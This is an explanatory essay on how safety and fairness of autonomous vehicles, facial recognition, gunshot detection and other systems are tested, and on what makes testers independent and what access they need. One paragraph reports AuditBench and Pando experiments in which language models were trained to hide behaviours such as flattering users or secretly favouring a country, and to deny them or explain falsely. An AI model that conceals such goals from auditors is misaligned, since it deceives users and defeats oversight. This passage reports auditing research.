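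The miles needed can increase after an update. If an assessor was 90% confident in the old design but is only 70% confident in a heavily retrained one, the table above gives 194 million clean miles instead of 69 million. Zhao and colleagues also advise against basing safety claims on a falling trend in disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over, because the next version may not continue the trend. Waymo's total mileage covers many software releases, so it is better evidence of how well the company manages its updates than of how safe the latest release is.

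Retesting facial recognition is much cheaper, because a laboratory can run each new version through stored video. But a threshold set for the old version may not suit the new one. According to the College of Policing, the numerical templates that represent faces are specific to each algorithm. When a force changes algorithms, it has to create new templates for its watchlist, and the same similarity score may no longer mean the same thing.

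### The case against waiting

More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If automated vehicles could prevent some of these deaths, each year of extra testing means that people die who could have been saved. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared two policies. One allows automated vehicles to be sold when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other delays sales until they are 75% or 90% safer.

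Kalra and Groves modelled 500 possible futures. Early release saved more lives in the short term in most of them. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths, and in some cases it cost more than half a million lives. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the futures:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
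| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release scenario, the cars are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035 because they improve as they drive more miles. Most of the benefit comes from this improvement and the 20-year head start. The direct benefit is small in the first years. If cars that were 10% safer than human drivers drove 5% of all miles, they would prevent about 185 of 37,000 deaths a year. Cars that were 90% safer would prevent about 1,700 with the same share of miles.

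The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the assumption that cars cannot improve quickly without widespread use. Kalra and Groves considered rapid improvement before deployment implausible, but Waymo's record is some evidence against them. After years of testing with safety drivers and in simulation, its driverless cars had far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers where they operate. This suggests that a company can make its cars far more than 10% safer than human drivers before they are common. RAND explains that the model calculates the consequences of the user's assumptions about how fast cars will spread and improve, and does not predict either.

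A second objection is that nobody could tell when a car had become 10% safer. Showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving by Kalra and Paddock's formula. A regulator trying to follow the early-release policy might approve a car that was 10% more dangerous. Kalra, who worked on both RAND studies, acknowledged that there was no accepted way to measure whether a car had reached a given level of safety.

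Early deaths could also turn the public against the technology. Kalra warned that a backlash might stop the industry and lead to "potentially the greatest loss of life over time", and thought the best policy was probably somewhere between the two. Christopher Morrison, an injury researcher quoted in Medical Xpress' *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (2017), found the statistical arguments sensible but said people's tolerance for machine error would matter too. The model also counts only total deaths. A pedestrian killed by an early car may have faced little risk from human drivers, and preventing deaths elsewhere does not make up for the family's loss.

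RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work. Readers can inspect the assumptions and judge them without knowing whether that is true.

### Does the argument apply to policing?

Delay can do harm in policing too, since a violent offender the cameras would have found may hurt someone else. The legal scholar Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, argues that bans and moratoria also "preclude generating the empirical evidence necessary for designing effective regulation". He opposes proposals to ban or suspend police facial recognition and to prohibit predictive policing. If Britain had adopted them, he writes, it would have lost years of experience, including more than 900 arrests of wanted people in one year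 and two independent audits of fairness. He still wants regulation, and proposes an independent oversight body and outside authorisation for some deployments.

The strongest support for his view is that some problems appear only in real conditions. NPL's street footage came from live police deployments, and a laboratory could not easily have recreated those crowds. But a moratorium could exempt research. NPL found the bias in the Police National Database's search software using volunteers' photographs, and it could have done so before any force used the software.

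Using a system does not automatically produce evidence about whether it works, either. Los Angeles used PredPol for about eight years without learning whether it reduced crime. The 900 arrests are also a poor measure of benefit, because police might have found some of those people anyway, and officers assigned to the cameras could have been doing other work. Policing has no measure of benefit as clear as road deaths, which the RAND model uses.

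Developers also have less opportunity to learn from police systems in use. Engineers know from a crash that something went wrong, but a suspect whom the cameras miss leaves no such evidence, so the maker cannot learn what to fix just by scanning more faces. The case for early release is therefore weaker for these tools than for cars, unless the police design each deployment to answer a question.

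### Staged rollout

The usual compromise is to release a system in stages. A car company might begin on a few streets with safety drivers, then remove the drivers, then expand to more of the city. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies followed by scheduled safety reviews, with rules that change as evidence accumulates. Salako and Muhammad describe "confidence bootstrapping", which uses a system's record of safe operation to set a cautious limit on the risk of the next stage.

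Testing stages should grow gradually because a longer stage is more likely to include a failure. If an assessor begins with no information and considers every failure rate equally likely, then after *n* miles without a failure, the chance that the next *m* miles will also be failure-free is about *n*/(*n* + *m*). That chance is 50% if the next stage doubles the total distance and 91% if it adds a tenth. Prior evidence of safety would raise both figures, but the larger step would still be riskier.

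The organisers need to set the stopping rules before they see any results. For live facial recognition with a limit of 1 false alert per 1,000 faces, a force might decide to stop if there were seven or more false alerts in the first 3,000 faces. A system exactly at the limit would produce that many only about 3% of the time. With one to six, the force would continue the stage. Without a fixed plan, a force or company could keep checking until the figures looked good. Checking five times during a trial, each time with a 5% risk of a false positive result, raises the overall risk to about 14%.

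Stopping rules based on failure counts do not work for the worst failures, because waiting for a statistically significant number of deaths would be indefensible. One death or serious near miss has to be enough to pause the rollout until investigators understand the cause. Small early stages will miss rare faults, so later stages need stopping rules too.

Staged rollout limits how many people face an untested system, but it still tests the system on people who never agreed to take part. Mansfield and Wayman require every volunteer in a biometric test to sign a consent form, and the 401 volunteers in NPL's test gave informed consent. Footage from that test also shows an estimated 132,000 passers-by, whom the police were scanning against a real watchlist. NPL held no identifying data on the passers-by and left them out of its analysis, whereas a staged rollout gets its results from people like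 them.

One defence of testing in public without individual consent is that people already share the road with learner drivers without being asked, and a well-run pilot may add less risk than learners do. The comparison is weaker for police trials, because a learner's neighbours can hope to benefit when the learner becomes a competent driver, while someone scanned in an early trial may get nothing in return. Testing repeatedly in one neighbourhood also makes its residents bear the risk for everyone else. Organisers cannot get signed consent from every pedestrian, but they can announce the trial, publish the stopping rules, give people a practical way to avoid it and compensate anyone it harms.

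Getting better evidence may require exposing more people to the technology. To show that each of six demographic groups has a false alert rate below 1 in 1,000, a police force would need about 18,000 different people to walk past the camera without a false alert. It is unlikely to recruit that many volunteers, but a camera on a busy shopping street can scan that many passers-by in a day.

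## What makes a tester independent?

A test with thousands of trials can still mislead if the tester has reason to please the maker. Nobody can observe a tester's motives, but a buyer or regulator can judge its independence by finding out:

- who chose the tester
- who pays, and whether the fee or the next contract depends on the result
- who decides what to test and how to score it
- who decides what to publish, and when
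- what other business the tester has with the maker
- who checks the tester's work

The best evidence that such arrangements change what testers report comes from a randomised experiment on factories in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat requires its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution in the air and wastewater, and report to the factory and the state regulator. Factories chose and paid their own auditors. On paper, the safeguards were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row, and could decertify anyone who filed false reports.

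For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories around two cities to the reform, which ran for two years.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
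| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees ($480) | A central fund, 45,000 rupees ($900) on average |
| What the fee depended on | Whatever the two sides agreed | Nothing in the first year; accuracy in the second |
| Who checked the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% without warning |

The usual fee was less than a proper audit cost, so some auditors were probably inventing readings. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges repeated measurements at factories in both groups. Under the usual system, auditors had reported 93% of factories as within the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'.

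The next table covers all the pollutants, using percentages derived from the researchers' estimates.

| | Within the limit, according to auditors | Within the limit, according to the colleges | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reform eliminated about 80% of the false passes. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of 34 in the second year), and the same firm reported fewer passes when the factory was not paying it. Replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones therefore cannot explain the drop.

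About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, because it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The average effect depends partly on a few extreme readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues thought the extreme readings were genuine, because those factories had a history of violations.

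The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it cannot show which part mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it began at the same time for every factory in the reformed group. The reforms probably depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors were not randomly assigned.

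Pollution is unusually easy to check because a second team can return to the same chimney within days, but nobody can repeat a million miles of driving under identical conditions. Reform may also help less where testers are already more honest. Better reports reduced pollution only where factories had reason to fear the regulator, so an accurate report on police software may change little if nobody can order the police to act on it.

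### How Evolv's "independent" test came about

Evolv, an American company, sells walk-through scanners meant to detect weapons without making people empty their pockets. In 2021 NCS4, a centre at the University of Southern Mississippi, tested the scanner at a stadium in Ohio. NCS4 scored it 2.84 out of 3 in its public report, and Evolv advertised the result as the work of "a trusted, fully independent third party".

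NCS4 had also written a private report, which scored the detection of large knives at 1.3 out of 3, according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*. The scanner missed the knife in ten of 24 walk-throughs, or 42%. With so few attempts, the true miss rate could be from about 22% to 63%, but even the lower figure matters to a school. The private report was 52 pages long and the public version 25, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*. The private report came out only because someone mistakenly sent it to IPVM, a trade publication that tests security equipment.

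The FTC took action against Evolv in November 2024. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, summarised allegations that Evolv had helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at NCS4's conferences. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* also reports that Evolv paid for the testing and set the evaluation criteria, and that neither side disclosed the payment. If these accounts are right, the maker paid for the test, influenced its scope and publication, and gave the tester other business.

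In October 2022 a student at a school with Evolv scanners was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that the equipment had reportedly missed. The school made the scanners more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. Evolv settled the FTC's case without admitting wrongdoing and said the agency had not challenged the "core efficacy" of its products. The settlement bars the company from misrepresenting test results and lets some schools cancel their contracts, but it does not require a new test.

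It is reasonable to keep some results private, because a list of weapons that get past a scanner would help an attacker. NCS4 could have addressed that concern by publishing the overall detection rate for knives and giving buyers the details in confidence. The concern also does not justify hiding who paid for the test.

Even a scrupulous tester can lose control of how a maker describes the tests. Evolv said a British company, Metrix NDT, had "tested and validated" its system. Metrix NDT replied that it had run tests but that "validated" was "not correct", because judging the results was outside its remit, according to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*. A testing contract could prevent this by requiring the tester's approval for any advertisement that mentions the test.

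Makers can also choose who tests their products by refusing other testers. Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, reports that Evolv and Flock, which makes number plate readers, refused to let IPVM obtain their equipment, although IPVM had tested all of Flock's major competitors. Refusing a tester is easier when a product runs through the maker's own cloud service, because the maker can control who uses it.

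### ShotSpotter and the choice of measure

A tester can do every calculation correctly and still give a misleading answer if the client has chosen a generous measure. SoundThinking's ShotSpotter uses microphones around a city to detect gunfire. Company staff listen to each suspicious sound and alert the police if they think it was a shot.

SoundThinking commissioned Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which put the system's accuracy in 2022 at 97.63% and its false positive rate at 0.36%. An alert counted as an error only if a police client reported it and SoundThinking agreed after a review. If officers searched a street, found nothing and didn't report an error, the alert counted as correct.

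City inspectors checked how often officers found evidence of a shooting after a ShotSpotter alert. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined 50,176 alerts and found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%. The figure rises to 10.9% if the roughly 8,300 alerts with no recorded outcome are excluded. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* found that police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts as shootings in the months it sampled.

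These figures don't contradict the 97%, because they depend on evidence of a shooting, while the 97% depends on complaints about errors. In June 2023, New York police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings, ruled out 47 and could not settle the other 771, so between 13% and 95% of the alerts were real gunfire. SoundThinking's measure counts nearly all the unsettled alerts as correct, while a confirmation rate counts them as false. Some of the unsettled alerts were surely real, since a shot that hits nobody may leave no witness and no casing that officers can find. The police also objected that later evidence sometimes confirms a shooting, but they do not record when this happens.

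Edgeworth tested whether clients' failure to report errors distorted its result. Removing the clients that reported the fewest potential errors lowered the accuracy by less than 1%. That test compares clients with one another, so it cannot reveal errors that all of them miss. They may all miss some because officers who find an empty street often cannot tell whether the sound was a gunshot or a firework. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) criticised the company for not subjecting its results to enough independent repetition or review. A tester could get a firmer answer by firing guns and setting off fireworks at known times and places, without warning the staff who listen to the recordings.

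New York's police had agreed in their contract to an even more generous measure, which divides the number of alerts by the total of alerts and shootings that the system missed or dismissed. In Manhattan in January 2022, 102 alerts and 20 such shootings gave a score of 84%, below the target of 90%. If SoundThinking had sent 78 more alerts that month, all of them false, the score would have reached 90%.

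SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, also commissioned Edgeworth Analytics to review a critical study by the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group. Edgeworth announced its criticisms of that study together with an earlier accuracy audit, and SoundThinking has since cited Edgeworth's work as independent confirmation of the 97% figure. The audit's weakness is its scope, which a reader who sees only "independent audit" on the cover would not notice. None of this suggests that Edgeworth's calculations were wrong.

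### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can delegate some of the work of certifying a new aircraft to the manufacturer's own employees, who are supposed to put the agency's interests first while they do it. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees had this role, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them.

The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but key FAA staff did not learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. Congressional investigators later published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents with delegated powers had perceived possible "undue pressure".

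Delegation was probably not the only cause. An outside engineer who received the same incomplete documents might also have approved the aircraft. But some of the people best placed to notice the problem depended on Boeing for their salaries and promotions, and the FAA had too few experts to check much of their work. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA a say in which employees may act on its behalf, and made it an offence for managers to interfere with those employees.

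### New York City's hiring audits

A law that requires an outside audit does not ensure that the audit will be useful. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary. The law bars auditors who helped to build, sell or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did.

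Auditors only have to compare how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group or gives them high scores. They do not have to check whether it picks good workers, and no result counts as a failure.

For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for job applicants. These counts do not show that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. An outside searcher cannot tell whether an employer has no such tool, ignored the law, or withheld an audit because it disliked the result.

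Another 2024 study, based on interviews, found that auditors and other experts were unsure who counted as independent and struggled to get the data they needed. Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17 possible cases.

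Nobody has repeated the bias audits the way the colleges repeated the pollution readings, so it is unknown whether auditors skew their results to please clients. The known failures occurred before the audits, when employers decided whether the law applied to them and the city barely checked.

### Public bodies as interested parties

A police force that commissions a test of a system it already uses has a stake in the result. A bad result may embarrass the officials who bought the system, help defendants challenge past cases and force officers to give up a tool they like. Chicago's police asked to extend their $33 million ShotSpotter contract nine months before it expired and well before the inspector general reported. In New York, the police justified the system by citing faster response times but did not compare them with response times for emergency calls about outdoor gunfire. When the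 comptroller's auditors made that comparison for June 2023, they found an advantage of 98 seconds, far less than the five minutes in published claims.

Independence also depends on who controls when results are published. The Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's test of the Police National Database software eight months after receiving the final report. A contract could prevent such delays by letting the tester publish on a fixed date, whatever the client thinks of the findings.

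City inspectors also work for the government that bought the system, but the police do not choose them, set their questions or approve their reports. New York's comptroller, for example, is elected separately from the mayor. A university hired by the buyer is less independent. The city of Fayetteville, North Carolina, hired Duke University's Wilson Center for Science and Justice to produce *Evaluation of Fayetteville’s ShotSpotter Installation* (2025). ShotSpotter's maker, SoundThinking, did not choose the evaluator, but the city did, and it might want to defend its purchase.

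### The case against full separation

Developers know their systems best, and an outsider who uses the wrong settings can make a good product look bad. In NIST's face recognition tests, developers configure their own programs but never see the photographs, so NIST can use their knowledge and keep control of the test. Developers can also correct factual errors in a draft report, provided the tester decides which changes to accept and publishes a list of the requested changes. If NCS4 had published such a list, every school that read its report could have seen what Evolv asked it to change.

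Expert testers are also scarce. In 2019 the acting head of the FAA told senators that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Few laboratories can test crowd-scanning cameras or driverless cars, and a ban on anyone who has ever worked with a maker might leave no competent testers. Random assignment achieves less in a small market, because each laboratory can expect to test the same companies' products again. Repeat tests by a second team and disclosure of past work would then matter more.

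Too much distance can make testing worse. In a 2004 study of American company accounts, Carcello and Nagy found that fraudulent reporting was more likely in an auditor's first three years with a client than later, possibly because new auditors understand the business less well. Duflo and colleagues accept that assignments should last longer than a year where a tester needs time to learn a client's affairs. Longer assignments need not bring back the conflict of interest if the client can neither choose nor dismiss the tester.

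Expense is a weaker objection, at least in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water, though they called these estimates tentative. A similar calculation for police software would be harder because there is no agreed figure for the cost of a mistaken stop.

### Accrediting AI auditors

Several recent initiatives aim to set standards for auditors. In July 2025 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/IEC 42006, which requires bodies that certify companies' management of AI to show that they are competent and impartial. These bodies assess a company's procedures rather than how often its product fails. In September 2025 the British government published a plan for the AI assurance industry that starts with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and could lead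 to professional certification.

SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, went further. It would have had the state license private organisations to certify AI developers, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. If developers could choose among competing certifiers, they could have shopped for a lenient one, as Gujarat's factories did with auditors, and the certificate would have been more valuable. The state could have revoked a certifier's licence for being too lenient, but only if someone found out.

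In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched an institute called AVERI to promote independent audits of leading AI companies. He and his colleagues proposed four levels of assurance, so that readers could distinguish a brief review based largely on a company's own information from an audit thorough enough to rule out deliberate deception. A label showing the level of assurance would have helped schools interpret Evolv's report.

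Accreditation can keep out incompetent testers, and the threat of losing it may deter some dishonest ones. But every auditor in the Gujarat experiment already held a certificate from the regulator, and when factories chose and paid them, 29% of their readings were false passes. Their reports became more accurate when factories stopped choosing and paying them and someone else began repeating the measurements. An accrediting body could adopt rules under which it assigns testers itself and pays a second team to repeat a random sample of their tests.

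## What must a tester be able to see and do?

Even an independent tester can miss serious faults if the maker controls what the tester may see and do. To measure error rates, a tester usually has to run the version that the police or the public will get, at its real settings, on data the maker has not seen. Operating logs record what happened in use, and training data and code can help explain why a system fails. Makers often refuse access to all of these, sometimes by contract, and the law seldom requires them to grant it.

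### What each kind of access can establish

| The tester can | What this can establish | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Query a public or demonstration version | How that version responds to chosen inputs | Whether the police use the same version and settings |
| Run the deployed version at its real settings on the tester's own data | Error rates on cases with known answers | Why errors occur, and how staff respond to them |
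| Read operating logs | What the system reported and what staff did next | Events that nobody recorded, such as missed suspects |
| Examine training data | Mislabelled records and under-represented groups | How much these affect the results |
| Inspect code or model internals | Causes of faults, hidden functions, untested conditions | How the whole system performs on the street |

The dispute over the ACLU's test of Amazon's Rekognition shows why settings matter. The ACLU used the default threshold of 80%, and Amazon objected that it advised police to use a much higher one. But a sheriff's office in Oregon, then the best-known police customer, told Gizmodo in 2019 that it did not use a threshold at all, so neither setting matched its practice.

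The tester's data matter as much as the settings, because accuracy on clear photographs does not carry over to poorer images. In *Evaluating Facial Recognition Technology*, Ho, Black and colleagues therefore recommend that vendors let users test the software on images from their own operations and help them label the results.

It also helps a tester to see similarity scores rather than just "match" or "no match". The tester can then calculate the error rates at every threshold from one set of searches. Otherwise, the tester has to repeat the searches at each threshold, and the maker may not allow anyone to change the threshold.

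An outside tester may need permission from two organisations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points out that a company using someone else's model typically has the operating logs but not the model's internals, while an outside regulator usually starts with neither. In policing, the force has the alert records and the software maker has the code. Some records may not exist, as The Markup found when it looked for patrol records to check PredPol's forecasts.

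### Are queries enough?

Black-box tests, such as NIST's, use only a system's inputs and outputs. White-box access also lets the tester examine the model's internal workings. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that black-box tests can prove a fault exists but cannot rule faults out, because no tester can try every input. With white-box access to an image system, a tester can calculate which small changes to the pixels are most likely to cause an error, and so find weaknesses much faster than by guessing.

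Casper and colleagues also object that a tester who can only query a system cannot study its parts separately. For example, a face search product might reject poor photographs before matching the rest, and a tester who saw only the final results could credit the matching algorithm with accuracy that came from the filter. They therefore want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access too, meaning documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

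Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, see more value in queries. An output is direct evidence of what the system does, whereas a flaw in the training data may not affect anyone. The same test also works on products built in different ways, and the maker does not have to reveal how its product works. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum. They accept that some audits need more, but think full access to the development process is often unnecessary.

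Experiments on language models partly support both sides. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best black-box tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of easier models, but on others they helped little or lowered it.

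This is evidence against assuming that more access always produces a better audit. It is weaker evidence that access to a model's internals is useless, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often made poor use of what its tools revealed. *Pando* (2026) found that white-box methods added nothing when a model explained its decisions truthfully, but some helped when it gave no explanation or a false one. A face-matching program gives no explanation, so internal access might help there, but neither experiment tested one.

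Queries have another weakness, which is that the maker can change the system afterwards. Verma, Padala and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much worse a system could become while still giving the same answers on every case the auditor had checked. With two groups of equal size *s*, the gap between their approval rates can grow by

(*N* − *B*) / *s*

where *B* is the number of cases checked and *N* is the number of people whose result the company could change to widen the gap. Suppose a system approves 600 of 1,000 people in one group and 500 of 1,000 in another, a gap of 10 percentage points. The company could widen it by approving the 400 rejected people in the first group and rejecting the 500 approved people in the second, so *N* is 900. If the auditor checks 300 of those cases, the gap could still grow by 60 points, to 70.

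This is a worst case, since it assumes a company that wants to discriminate and a model flexible enough to let it do so undetected. But an honest company's update can also change results on cases nobody checked, so the tester, or someone the tester trusts, needs a way to confirm that the version in use is the version tested.

### The Bridges judgment

In England and Wales, a police force cannot excuse its failure to check for bias by saying that the supplier's data are secret. The Court of Appeal established this in *R Bridges v CC South Wales* (2020). Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, had challenged South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition, which used NEC software. He argued, among other things, that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, the same duty that later led Essex Police to write its equality impact assessment.

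Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, said that an unbalanced training set can make face recognition less accurate for some groups, and that he could not assess NEC's software without knowing what its training set contained. An NEC manager replied that the details were commercially sensitive. He did say the set contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but nobody outside the company could check this.

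The force relied on an officer's analysis of 290 alerts, which found no sign of bias. Of the 208 false alerts, 124 were for men and 84 for women. The officer needed to know how many men and women had walked past the cameras to compare their error rates, but the force had deleted the data on almost everyone who did not trigger an alert. Men had the higher false alert rate if women made up more than about 40% of the passers-by, and women had the higher rate if they made up less. The ethnicity figures were even less informative, because only about three of the false alerts were for people whom the force did not class as "white north European".

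The court accepted that deleting the data protected people's privacy, but held that the software still needed testing. It found that the force had never tried to satisfy itself, "either directly or by way of independent verification", that the software was free of unacceptable bias. NEC's wish for confidentiality might be understandable, but the force could not delegate its duty to the company. Having officers review every match before acting was not enough either, partly because people also make mistakes when identifying faces.

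The judges neither found the software biased nor ordered NEC to release its training data. In *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, legal scholars Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) treat the case as guidance on whether the government or the person affected must test an algorithm for discrimination. The ruling puts the first burden on the public body, which is sensible because Bridges could not test the software himself.

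The direct way to find out whether software makes more errors with one group is to measure the errors, as NPL later did for NEC's software. Training data would not have been enough to tell, because software trained on a balanced set can still make more errors with one group.

The judgment did not ensure that other forces tested their systems before rollout. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment*, Essex Police had not carried out or commissioned any formal testing of its system by 16 January 2025, about five months after it began scanning crowds. The force said its contract required the supplier to ensure sufficient testing. No court has ruled on whether this arrangement was lawful, but it is hard to reconcile with a duty that a force cannot delegate.

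### Washington State's testing clause

The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 43.386.050* (2020) requires an agency that deploys facial recognition to make its provider offer an interface, or other technical means, for "legitimate, independent, and reasonable tests" of accuracy and of unfair differences between groups. If a test finds a material unfair difference, the provider has 90 days to develop and carry out a plan to reduce it.

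Microsoft, which supported the law, already let outsiders test its system through an interface, its witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to openparliament.ca. The witness added that police should also test a system in operational conditions instead of just taking the vendor's word for its accuracy. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 43.386.040* (2020) separately requires agencies to run an operational test before deployment if they will use the system for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people.

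The testing clause does not require anyone to carry out a test. It lets the provider choose the technical means, and does not require the interface to run the same version, at the same threshold, as the police use. A tester who wants the provider to correct a difference must also hand over the method and data in enough detail for the provider to reproduce the test. That is fair to a provider who doubts the result, but the provider could then train its software on those faces and pass the next test without improving the software for anyone else.

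The ACLU of Washington opposed the bill partly because it had no mechanism for making agencies comply. No published test appears to have relied on the clause. Researchers may not have needed it for products they could already reach online, and a university has little reason to pay for a test when only the provider has to act on the result.

### What code reviews found

Courts have ordered reviews of forensic software, and two of these reviews give an idea of how useful access to source code is. The first concerned the Alcotest, a breath-testing device that New Jersey uses to prosecute drunk drivers. Twenty defendants challenged it, and a retired judge heard four months of testimony before finding it reliable, subject to some changes. The New Jersey Supreme Court then sent the case back to him so that the defendants' experts could examine the source code. Its order, reproduced in its *State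 v. Chun* opinion, let the defendants propose an independent software company but limited the review to whether the program reliably analysed, recorded and reported test results.

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008) describes a programming error that the review found. When a driver's first two breath samples disagreed too much, the device took a third, and the error could then make it report the wrong final result. The review also found that a safeguard meant to shut the device down after a catastrophic error was switched off. The court ordered corrections and told the state to recalculate every result based on three samples, but it found few other real errors and ruled the device scientifically reliable.

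Code access therefore helped the experts see where to look, although it did not discredit the device. The main error might also have been found without it. The Alcotest printed the individual measurements correctly, so anyone who recalculated the final result from a three-sample printout could have noticed the discrepancy.

The second review found a more serious problem: an undisclosed function in New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool left some of the DNA data out of the calculation. The city's medical examiner had developed the program to analyse DNA mixtures from several people. It estimated how many times more likely the DNA evidence would be if the suspect had contributed to the mixture than if a stranger had. For more than five years, defence experts could not see the code, while the laboratory used the program in over 1,300 criminal cases. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the laboratory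 to show the code to a defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, who found the function.

Jeanna Matthews and colleagues measured the effect in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019). The function had operated on 104 of the 439 samples (24%) in the laboratory's validation study, and it skewed results towards including people whose DNA was not in the sample. An outsider running the program on known samples might have noticed odd results, but would have struggled to discover that the program was discarding data. The laboratory defended its work, but had moved to a different program by 2017.

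Code review is likely to reveal less about a face-matching network, because its behaviour depends mainly on millions of numbers learned from data rather than on written rules that an expert could read and question. But ordinary code still prepares the images, applies the threshold and records the result. A mistake in this kind of code made West Midlands Police's violence model look more accurate than it was.

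Testers also need maintenance records, because code doesn't show how people maintain a device. In 2018 New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled out more than 20,000 Alcotest results because a police sergeant, Marc Dennis, had failed to make a required temperature check during calibration. In a later case about the people affected, the court considered a 180-page spreadsheet of calibrations and solution changes on every Alcotest in the state from November 2008 to June 2016.

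### Contracts and lawsuits

New Jersey's experts could read the Alcotest's code, but independent scientists could not buy the device. Denbeaux, Kahl and colleagues report in *The Untestable Drunk Driving Test* that the state's contract with the manufacturer, Draeger, prohibited reverse engineering. In 2008 Nicholas Snow, a Seton Hall University chemist who co-wrote the report, asked to buy an Alcotest for his laboratory, and Draeger refused. When he asked whether the state could approve the purchase, a vice president replied that this was "Draeger's decision and Draeger's policy only".

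The refusal mattered because some doubts about the device did not concern its code. Denbeaux and colleagues cite studies in which people who held their breath for 15 seconds before a breath test raised their reading by up to 12%, while 20 seconds of rapid breathing lowered it by 11%. Scientists could only find out how far this applies to the Alcotest by testing people on one. Draeger might reasonably have worried that the results would help drivers cheat, but a university could have agreed to keep some details private.

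Some software licences allow testing but forbid customers to publish the results. Courts do not always uphold such terms. In 2003 a New York court ruled against Network Associates, a security software company that had barred customers from publishing reviews or benchmark results without its permission. Such a ruling helps a tester who already has the product, but it does not oblige a company to sell to a critic.

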